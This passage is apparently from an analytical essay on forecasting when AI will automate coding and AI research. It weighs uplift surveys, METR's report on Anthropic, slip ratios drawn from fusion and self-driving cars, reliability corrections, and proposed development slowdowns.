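| Current uplift of 4 | 2.7 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Current uplift of 1.04 | 8.9 | 44 | April 2030 |

The required uplift, which nobody can observe yet, makes little difference to the forecast date. Raising it from 20 to 32 delays the date by less than four months. This is an advantage over the time horizon method. However, the date depends heavily on the current uplift and its doubling time, and the evidence on both is poor.

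The value of 4 comes from an April 2026 survey of Anthropic's staff, and the value of 1.04 comes from METR's (2026) experiments with open-source developers. Newly recruited developers took 4% less time with AI, and returning participants from an earlier study took 18% less, though neither result ruled out a slowdown. METR thinks the true speed-up could be much higher, because the developers and tasks that benefit most from AI tended to drop out of the experiment. It also warns that developers' own estimates can be quite unreliable.

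The doubling time relies on the same kind of survey. Anthropic's staff reported that uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so uplift minus 1 grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. Lifland and his co-authors lengthened this to 3.5 months because Anthropic's Mythos model was ahead of the company's usual trend. Kokotajlo chose 5 months, partly out of respect for researchers who thought growth was slower. Steady exaggeration in the surveys would distort the doubling time less than the current uplift, but if staff became more enthusiastic each month, growth would look faster than it was.

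The three authors also made overall forecasts, which draw on the full model and their own judgement.

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The horizon, revenue and uplift methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which Lifland and colleagues found encouraging. But Kokotajlo chose the inputs for all three, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if three people had chosen them independently. The table also shows that people who share a model can disagree by forty years about how late the Automated Coder might come.

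### Grading *AI 2027*

The same group has the most detailed record to check. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) described month by month how AI might automate AI research and become superintelligent during 2027. The group considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their medians were later than the title often leads readers to assume. Kokotajlo's median moved from 2027 to 2028 while they were writing, and *Introducing AI 2027* suggests reading the scenario as an 80th-percentile case for speed.

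Lifland and Kokotajlo grade the scenario by comparing the pace of actual progress with the pace it predicted. If a measure has made half the progress predicted to date, its pace is 50%. In February 2026 they put the overall pace at about 65%. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories would have given 75%. In August, with more data, they put it at 70 to 90%, depending on which measures they included and how they combined them. If progress continued at that pace, events would take 1.1 to 1.4 times as long as in the scenario, a small slip ratio compared with those of fusion or self-driving cars.

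This is a good result for a scenario that was faster than most of its authors expected. But they scored it themselves, and benchmark scores and company revenue count for a lot in the overall figure. They estimated that coding uplift, which drives the scenario's most dramatic events, was much further behind than the other measures.

### METR's report on Anthropic

On 5 November 2026 METR published a report that changed the authors' view of uplift. METR staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, studying internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, but said they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

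Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's combined benchmark index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models reduced the estimate to 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because it tunes its models less closely to benchmarks.

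METR's staff then guessed that AI was responsible for "perhaps" 80% of the current acceleration. They were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). Readers can't check the reasoning, because Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information and, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), redacted most of the evidence the staff found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers.

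A doubling of overall progress would require researchers to work much more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why, and her argument can be worked through with simple numbers:

1. Before the speed-up, training compute and better algorithms each contributed one unit of progress a year, two in total.
2. Progress doubles to four units. Compute still contributes one, so algorithms must contribute three.
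3. Researchers need both labour and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally, and computing for experiments hasn't grown faster, tripling the output takes nine times the labour.
4. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the labour needed keeps rising.

Cotra estimates about 10 but calls this very uncertain. Anthropic's staff informally report 12. Cotra works at METR, but she did not work on the report or see the redacted evidence.

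Step 3 may be wrong about compute. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that Anthropic probably did give its researchers much more compute for experiments. METR's conclusion about training compute wouldn't rule this out. If Tadepalli is right, AI's share of the acceleration could be well below 80%.

### How the forecast changed on 10 November

Five days after METR's report, Lifland and colleagues published their forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. They also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to outperform top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks would arrive before 2028. They calculated that AI was now speeding up Anthropic's progress by a factor of 1.7. That increase of 0.7 is about 80% of the 0.9 increase in METR's estimate. It would put the speedup five months ahead of *AI 2027*, although in the summer this had been one of the measures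 furthest behind.

Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their own model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026. At 4%, the odds against it were 24 to 1. For a forecaster who trusted the model to think the speed-up as likely as not, METR's report would have to be 24 times as likely if the speed-up was real as if it was not. It is hard to have that much confidence in an estimate that ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 and relies on hidden evidence. Lifland and colleagues instead concluded that their model had probably been wrong. That is a reasonable response to a surprise, but their new date still depends on a model they no longer fully trust.

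They produced new dates in several ways. One was to keep only the simulated futures with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November, which gave a median date of February 2027 for a Superhuman AI Researcher. In Kokotajlo's version of the model, fewer than one in 25 of the original simulations met this condition. When they also required a speed-up of only 1.2-fold in May, the date moved later, because the growth needed between May and November was slower. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

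Tadepalli, who at first largely endorsed METR's findings, thinks people are revising their forecasts too quickly. METR studied the automation of AI research. Even if that research speeds up, the findings are no reason to stop believing that AI will struggle to learn fields where data are scarce and success is hard to define.

### Google DeepMind's opposite finding

In October 2026, a few weeks before METR's report, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. Both findings could be right, since Anthropic may have better internal models or use them more in research. But the November forecast uses one company's acceleration as evidence of what AI can do. DeepMind has strong models too, and if AI is not speeding up its progress, a forecaster should be less sure that AI explains METR's figure. The estimate of 1.4 across all developers would be much less surprising.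 If AI caused 80% of that increase, it would have contributed a factor of about 1.3 instead of 1.7.

DeepMind's position has since become less clear. According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said in an interview published on 29 November that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the lab's recent progress. By this he meant AI helping scientists to design, train and debug its successors. AI could do much of that work without speeding up research overall, if other parts of the process still held it back. The interview gives no figures to compare with the October report, so the report remains the better evidence, but it may already be out of date.

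### Can a forecaster's revisions be predictable?

A good forecaster should not be able to tell in advance which way their probability will move on average. If they expect next month's evidence to raise it, they already have a reason to raise it today. In symbols, if *P*ₜ is today's probability of an event:

E[*P*ₜ₊₁] = *P*ₜ

Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance of an Automated Coder by 2030 and thinks there is a 60% chance that the next batch of results will raise this estimate to 50%. In the other 40% of cases, the estimate must then fall to 25% on average. Frequent small increases are fine as long as rarer, larger decreases balance them.

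The rule applies to probabilities, not median dates. In Davidson's formula for a long wait, each year without success moves the median later. The forecaster can predict this shift, which is balanced by the small chance of success each year. Repeatedly moving the median later is therefore less suspicious than repeatedly moving it earlier.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Event |
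|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | Automated Coder |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Automated Coder |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | Automated Coder |
| November 2026 | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 | Superhuman AI Researcher |

Before the first row of the table, Kokotajlo had moved his dates later twice, from 2027 to 2028 before *AI 2027* came out and then further during 2025. All three revisions in 2026 moved them earlier. The AI Futures Project opened its April update with "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" These five revisions, two later and then three earlier, don't show a persistent bias in direction. If each revision were equally likely to go either way, about a third of five-revision series would change direction at most once.

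The size of the revisions is more worrying. Lifland gave an Automated Coder a 50% chance by January 2030, then three months later thought a Superhuman AI Researcher, normally a later milestone in the model, would probably arrive in 2027. A forecaster can overreact to every piece of news and still pass the test on direction, because the errors alternate. By the time the event is settled, the squared changes in a well-judged probability should add up, on average, to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the starting probability. For someone who starts at 50%, that is 0.25. Falling to 20%, returning to 50% and rising to 80% already adds up to 0.27. Medians for different milestones can't show whether Kokotajlo or Lifland has moved more than this, but a fixed question, such as the chance of an Automated Coder by the end of 2028, would show it if they answered it in every update.

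Cotra's record is more one-sided. By 2022, her median for transformative AI had moved from the 2050s to 2040. In January 2026 she forecast time horizons, and within weeks she thought that forecast was much too conservative. Two changes of mind in the same direction prove little, but a forecaster who keeps finding progress faster than expected should ask whether each revision was large enough.

In November, many other forecasters also moved their dates earlier. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) covers new forecasts from Dwarkesh Patel and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, along with the views of many sceptics. METR's report prompted many of these revisions, so they do not independently confirm one another and will be wrong together if METR's estimate is too high.

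The November forecast can be scored by the end of 2027. If expert-beating AI has not arrived by then, an author who gave it a 65% chance will have a Brier score of 0.42, and one who gave it 35% will have 0.12. If it has arrived, the scores will be reversed.

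## Correcting AI timeline models for the record of other technologies

A forecaster can make five corrections to an AI timeline model that keep its central trend but allow for the kinds of error people made in forecasting cars, fusion and solar power. Some corrections overlap, so applying all five at full strength would count the same delay twice.

### Separate dates for capability, dependable use and adoption

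Self-driving cars are the best example of why forecasts should date each milestone separately. Karpathy had a perfect ride in a self-driving car ten years before the San Francisco service opened, and the cars still aren't widely adopted.

The forecaster draws a date for the capability from its probability distribution, adds a random lag until the product is dependable, then adds a second random lag until most potential users have it. Repeating this thousands of times gives a distribution for each milestone. Adding the medians instead would usually give dates that are too early, because a few very long lags make the totals later.

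Capability may itself need more than one date, because a single date for "AI that can do research" would hide the difference between software tasks and tasks that require judgement. METR's November update included judgement tasks such as designing new tests for AI. METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In the same update, time horizons on software tasks were growing tenfold a year.

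The best objection to applying other technologies' adoption lags to AI is that AI companies are their own first customers. A company that trains a better coding model can start using it within days to build the next one, without persuading a regulator or a buyer. The lags should therefore be close to zero for AI research and much longer for hospitals, so a forecaster needs a separate set for each use.

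### The reliability a job needs

METR's main measure is the length of task that an AI completes half the time, and few employers would accept a 50% failure rate. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple way to convert that measure to a higher standard. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, assumed that an AI agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counting in the minutes a person would need:

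*S*(*t*) = 0.5^(*t*/*h*)

Here *S* is the chance of completing a task that takes a person time *t*, and *h* is the 50% horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task. This would happen if a long task were a chain of steps and the agent could not recover from a failure at any step.

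If *h* is the 50% horizon, the horizon for any other success rate *p* is *h* × ln(*p*)/ln(0.5). The table applies this to an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours, about what the best models reached in November 2026. The last column shows how much later agents would reach a given task length at the higher success rate than at 50%, if horizons double every four months.

| Success rate needed | Share of the 50% horizon | Horizon | Extra wait |
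|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1/3 | 13 hours | 7 months |
| 90% | 1/7 | 6 hours | 11 months |
| 99% | 1/69 | 35 minutes | 24 months |
| 99.9% | 1/693 | 3.5 minutes | 38 months |

Requiring 99% reliability adds about two years to the forecast. Ord estimated about four years because METR's doubling time was seven months when he wrote. Each additional nine, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, takes another 3.3 doublings, which fits Karpathy's "march of nines".

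This correction applies to published forecasts too. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's spring survey expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks 80% of the time by 2030. By Ord's formula, reaching 99% reliability on those tasks would take another 4.5 doublings in task length, or 18 months if the length doubles every four months. It would take longer at the slower pace those experts expected.

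### Testing the constant failure rate

METR also measures 80% horizons, so the formula can be checked. The figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet come from Ord's paper, and those for the two OpenAI models from tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*.

| Model | 50% horizon | Predicted 80% horizon | Measured 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 19 minutes | 15 minutes |
| o3 | 92 minutes | 30 minutes | 20 minutes |
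| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 44 minutes | 25 minutes |

All three measured horizons are 21% to 43% shorter than predicted. Ord had considered the Claude result close enough, given the noise in the data. But in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), he abandoned the assumption of a constant failure rate. Gus Hamilton had fitted a Weibull distribution, which allows the failure rate to rise or fall during a task, and the fitted rate fell for every AI model he tested.

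If agents fail most often near the start of a task, they do worse on short tasks than Ord's formula predicts, and their 99% horizons are shorter. For GPT-5, Ord's formula gives a 99% horizon of two minutes. The type of curve METR uses, drawn through both of GPT-5's measured horizons, gives 29 seconds, and a Weibull curve through the same two points gives 14 seconds. At a four-month doubling time, the extra wait for 99% reliability would be 24, 33 and 37 months respectively.

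These are long extrapolations from two points. Ord reports that in Hamilton's fits, the 99% horizon from the Weibull curve is a twentieth of the one from the type of curve METR uses, a difference equal to 17 months of progress. Ord also reports that the data can't show which curve is right. A model should therefore use a range for this delay, with two years near the bottom.

The strongest objection is that people don't meet such standards either. In METR's data, people completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. They also completed over 20% of those that took twelve hours, whereas a constant failure rate would predict about 0.4%. (Ord's paper gives 6.25%, but twelve hours is eight half-lives of an hour and a half.) Ord suggests that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, though the figures also mix people of different ability. A fair standard for a job is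 the reliability of the people who now do it, after colleagues have checked their work, and for many jobs that may be well below 99%.

### When checking and retrying remove the delay

If an agent succeeds half the time and its attempts are independent, at least one of seven will succeed 99.2% of the time. Someone who can recognise the success gets 99% reliability immediately, at up to seven times the cost of a single attempt, instead of waiting two years for a more reliable agent. Three things can prevent this.

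An AI agent's repeated attempts at the same task often aren't independent. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis of METR's repeated runs, which all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if failures had been independent. GPT-5's results varied on only about a third of the tasks near its 50% horizon. If it succeeded half the time on those tasks, its overall chance of succeeding at least once would rise from 50% with one attempt to only 66% with seven.

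The checker can also be wrong. Suppose it accepts every correct answer and 10% of incorrect ones. If half of all attempts are correct, about 91% of accepted answers will be correct, no matter how often the agent retries. For 99% of accepted answers to be correct, the checker can accept only about 1% of incorrect ones. Proof-checking software easily meets that standard, but a manager reading a market report may not.

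Finally, a failed attempt has to be harmless. A robotaxi can't drive the same journey seven times and keep the best result.

Clustered failures also complicate Ord's later finding. Zhao shows that a falling failure rate across a set of tasks doesn't prove the rate falls within any one task. Some tasks may be harder per minute than others. Hard tasks produce many of the failures among short tasks, and easy tasks account for most of the successes among long ones, so the combined curve falls more and more slowly even if every task has a constant rate.

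Splitting a long task into shorter ones might help more than Ord's formula implies. In four experiments on two open models, Zhao found that asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate on the first steps, which were the same in both versions. The largest part of the effect seemed to come from the longer lists in the longer task's prompt. Checking each piece before starting the next would avoid some of these errors and stop others from spreading, but someone still has to know how to divide the work and check the pieces.

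### An uncertain slip ratio

The slip ratio was 3 for NIF's ignition target, 2 for Urmson's driverless car target, and 0.3 for the IEA's solar forecast. These cases support multiplying the time a model gives by an uncertain ratio that can be above or below 1.

Suppose a model forecasts a milestone in two years. The forecaster can't tell whether AI will behave more like technologies that arrive roughly on time or those that arrive late, and gives each group half the weight. In both groups, the ratio of actual to forecast time is lognormal, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve, and the spread is that curve's standard deviation. The on-time group has a median ratio of 1 and a spread of 0.5, which puts about two-thirds of cases within a factor of 1.6 of the median. The late group has a median of 2.5 and a spread of 0.7, which puts about two-thirds of cases within a factor of 2.

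If *w* is the weight on the on-time group, the chance of arrival within *t* years is:

*P*(*t*) = *w* × Φ(ln(*t*/2)/0.5) + (1 − *w*) × Φ(ln(*t*/5)/0.7)

Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below the value in brackets. The 2 and the 5 are the median waits, in years, for the on-time and late groups. Within two years, the on-time group has a 50% chance of arrival and the late group 9.5%, which average to 30%. Within five years, the chances are 97% and 50%, which average to 73%.

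The weights could come from the seven questions about features such as short development cycles and easily checked results. A simple rule is to set *w* to the technology's score on these questions divided by seven.

| Score | Weight on the on-time group | Within 2 years | Within 5 years | Within 10 years | Median wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.5, as for AI mathematics | 93% | 47% | 93% | 99% | 2.1 years |
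| 3.5 | 50% | 30% | 73% | 92% | 2.9 years |
| 2, as for fusion | 29% | 21% | 63% | 88% | 3.8 years |

The chance of arrival within two years falls by more than half from the top row to the bottom, with no change to the model. This large a difference depends on totals that were wrong about both mRNA vaccines and quantum computers, so a cautious forecaster would keep the weights nearer the middle than this rule does and publish the result for several weights.

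The weights should also change as time passes. If two years pass without the milestone, the late group becomes more plausible, so its weight in the middle row rises from 50% to 64%. The chance that the milestone arrives in the following three years is then about 62%.

The invented case also makes surprises like solar power very unlikely. It puts the chance of a ratio of 0.3 or less at about 1 in 200, yet the IEA's forecast and Coulom's guess about Go both had ratios that low. Anyone who thinks AI might bring a similar surprise should add a third group with a median well below 1.

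The best objection to using a slip ratio at all is double counting. Urmson's ratio of 2 already includes the years engineers spent making cars dependable, so adding two years for reliability to an AI forecast and then doubling the total counts that work twice. If a ratio was measured on dependable products, forecasters should apply it to the predicted time until AI has the capability and leave out the separate reliability correction.

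The slip ratio should also depend on who made the forecast. Sempere, a forecaster, argues in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* that expecting slow change is a good habit for short-range questions but may be a bad one over longer periods. Forecasters with this habit may already give dates that are too late, and applying a slip ratio based on builders' promises would then push those dates even later.

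### Money, chips, electricity and deliberate slowdowns

Congress never paid for the 1976 fusion plan, and governments supported solar power more than the IEA's main scenario assumed. Both cases show why forecasters should state the conditions their forecasts depend on and how likely those conditions are to hold.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that AI will automate AI research by 2030 if companies go as fast as they can, and 20% if there is a substantial slowdown. If the chance of a slowdown is 30%, the overall chance is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 20%, or 48%. The AI Futures Project's forecasts correspond to the 60%, so a reader who wants the overall chance has to estimate the other two numbers.

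The same method works for money, chips and electricity. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of an earlier METR update, argued that horizons had been growing unusually fast because companies were moving more of their computing to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. That share can't keep rising, so the analysis forecast that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027. In November, Kinniment and colleagues found horizons still doubling every 3.6 months, but the forecast also covers 2027.

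In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. He also announced an experiment in which Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on more capable ones, and suggested a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days for all companies. The estimates below are medians from Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, and assume that the waiting periods continue while AI takes over more of the research.

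| Measure | AI matches the best AI researchers | AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | 2 weeks later | 4 weeks later |
| 60 to 90-day wait | 2 months later | 3.5 to 5 months later |

Lifland estimates that the six-week pretraining delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Researchers can keep improving their methods during the delay, so the later training run benefits from those improvements.

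Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, got similar results for superintelligence, with a 14-day wait delaying it by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. They used the AI Futures Project's model, so the agreement isn't independent confirmation. The project also wants much larger slowdowns, which gives it a reason to find small ones inadequate. In November, it had concluded that the model was probably wrong about the current pace of progress. But even if the true effect of the pretraining delay were ten times larger, it would be only about a month.

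Larger slowdowns would affect a forecast far more than most errors in a model. In July the same group proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. A forecaster therefore needs separate scenarios for a short delay by one company and a long delay backed by governments.

These conditions depend on progress. Congress lost interest in fusion partly because progress was slow. With AI, fast progress may alarm governments into acting, so a slowdown is most likely in the futures where AI would otherwise arrive soonest.

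The main argument against conditional forecasts is that they are hard to score. Sempere points out that a high estimate of some risk may lead people to prevent it, and then nobody can check what would have happened otherwise. Forecasters can reduce this problem by publishing an unconditional probability alongside each conditional one, because the unconditional forecast can be scored whether or not the condition is met.

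### AI that speeds up its own development

Engineers have long used computers to design better computers, but people still did most of the thinking. If AI does the research too, progress could accelerate in a way that progress on fusion and self-driving cars never did. The nearest precedent is mathematics, where the rate at which people had solved famous problems stopped being a useful guide in 2026.

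A forecaster can include this in a model by letting the doubling time change. Suppose a goal is ten doublings away and the first takes four months. At a constant pace, reaching the goal takes 40 months. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, it takes 26 months. If good ideas become harder to find and each doubling takes 10% longer than the one before, it takes 64 months. So a small difference in the strength of the feedback moves the date by more than three years.

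Researchers are starting to measure the feedback. For METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud randomly assigned participants to one of two Claude models and gave them eight hours of working time to speed up a program that fine-tunes an AI model. Participants using the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what those using the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

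This design avoids the drop-out problem in METR's earlier experiments. But the study was a pilot with a single task, and that task suits AI because running time is easy to measure. The study also compared two models, so it doesn't show how much faster people work with AI than without it.

The evidence on complete automation is weaker. METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 in September and found it substantially better than its predecessor on tasks whose results can be checked. METR thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research, but was uncertain.

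A forecaster can apply the slip ratio from other technologies to the date when AI automates AI research. Until then, people still have to find out what is missing and build it, much as they did for self-driving cars. The ratios describe human researchers, so there is a good argument that they don't apply after AI takes over the research. For that period, the forecaster can use a separate and much wider distribution.

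Even then, faster research won't shorten tests that have to run in real time. Forecasters should also check whether a model already includes the feedback, as the AI Futures Model does, before moving its date earlier.

### What the AI Futures authors allow for unknowns

The model's developers adjust its output. For *AI 2027*, an earlier version gave December 2028 as the median date for an AI slightly more capable than an Automated Coder. Lifland gave 2030 instead, because he expected that unknown flaws had made the model's date too early. If 2030 means the middle of that year, his change was equivalent to applying a slip ratio of 1.4 to the time from April 2025. By August 2026, he thought 2030 looked closer to the truth.

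In August Lifland again set his date later than the model's, but by a smaller margin, because the new version had been tested more thoroughly. His reasons for the later date included possible unknown mistakes and the model's assumption that training data improve in step with algorithms. Companies may find good data harder to produce.

Brendan Halstead lowered the model's probability of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%, mainly because the model seemed too confident. The correction in the invented slip-ratio example is much larger, lowering the chance of arrival within five years from 97% to 73%.

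Kokotajlo set his date one month earlier than the model's because *AI 2027*'s record suggested a slightly earlier date. All three authors had the same model and largely the same evidence but made different adjustments, so the data do little to settle what the correction should be.

### Erdil's median of 2040

Ege Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, puts his median date for full automation at 2040. He explains why in a November conversation with Kokotajlo, published in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026).

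Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about a "software-only singularity". In this scenario, AIs find more efficient ways to use a fixed amount of computing power and a roughly fixed amount of real-world data, which produces better AIs that find further improvements, until perhaps ten years of progress happen in six months. Erdil thinks the evidence supports only a 10 to 20% chance of this in the next three years, while Kokotajlo thinks it is more likely than not. Kokotajlo narrowly expects AI to fully automate AI research in 2027, and thinks that weaknesses such as needing far more data than people do would then disappear quickly.

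Erdil's date is much later than a typical slip ratio would produce. Turning a two-year forecast into a thirteen-year wait takes a ratio of 6.5, which is larger than that of Simon's chess forecast. In the invented case, waits that long have only a 4% chance. Erdil is therefore rejecting the strong feedback behind the short forecasts, and someone who accepts that feedback can't reach his date by adding an ordinary allowance for delay.

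Erdil and Kokotajlo are closer on the next few years than their dates suggest. Erdil gives about a 20% chance that AI will be better than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gives over 50%. If such AI arrived by then, it would be fairly weak evidence for Kokotajlo's view over Erdil's, because Kokotajlo's probability is only about two and a half times as high. Erdil has also made predictions for 2027, which can be checked sooner. He expects AI to beat any video game on Steam, a large online games shop, and to control robots that fold laundry at about human speed.

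### Slow institutional change

Applying the view of the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan would leave a model's capability date roughly where it is and lengthen the lag before adoption. Their *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2025, compares AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world but not by themselves. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan still expect people and organisations to set the pace of AI's effects, but they give no slip ratio or date.

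Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan use medicine as their example, according to Neely (2026) in *The neglected quadrant in AI strategy*. AI may find promising drugs much faster, but clinical trials will still take years. Suppose a drug needs four years of discovery and six years of trials. If AI cuts discovery to a month, patients get the drug after just over six years instead of ten, and even faster discovery could save at most another month. If regulators find a safe way to halve the trials, the wait falls to about three years. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan want institutions to look for reforms like this, so the three don't treat today's delays as permanent.

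AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that within two to ten years AI will start improving itself and become capable enough to invalidate any estimate of its limits. Very capable AI might design trials that need fewer patients, or predict side effects so well that regulators ask for less evidence. But it could not find out in a month whether patients are still alive after five years. To decide sooner, regulators would have to accept a prediction instead, and how soon they would do that depends on how much they trust the AI.

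The mRNA vaccines support parts of both arguments. Regulators moved fast in an emergency, but they still waited for the trials.
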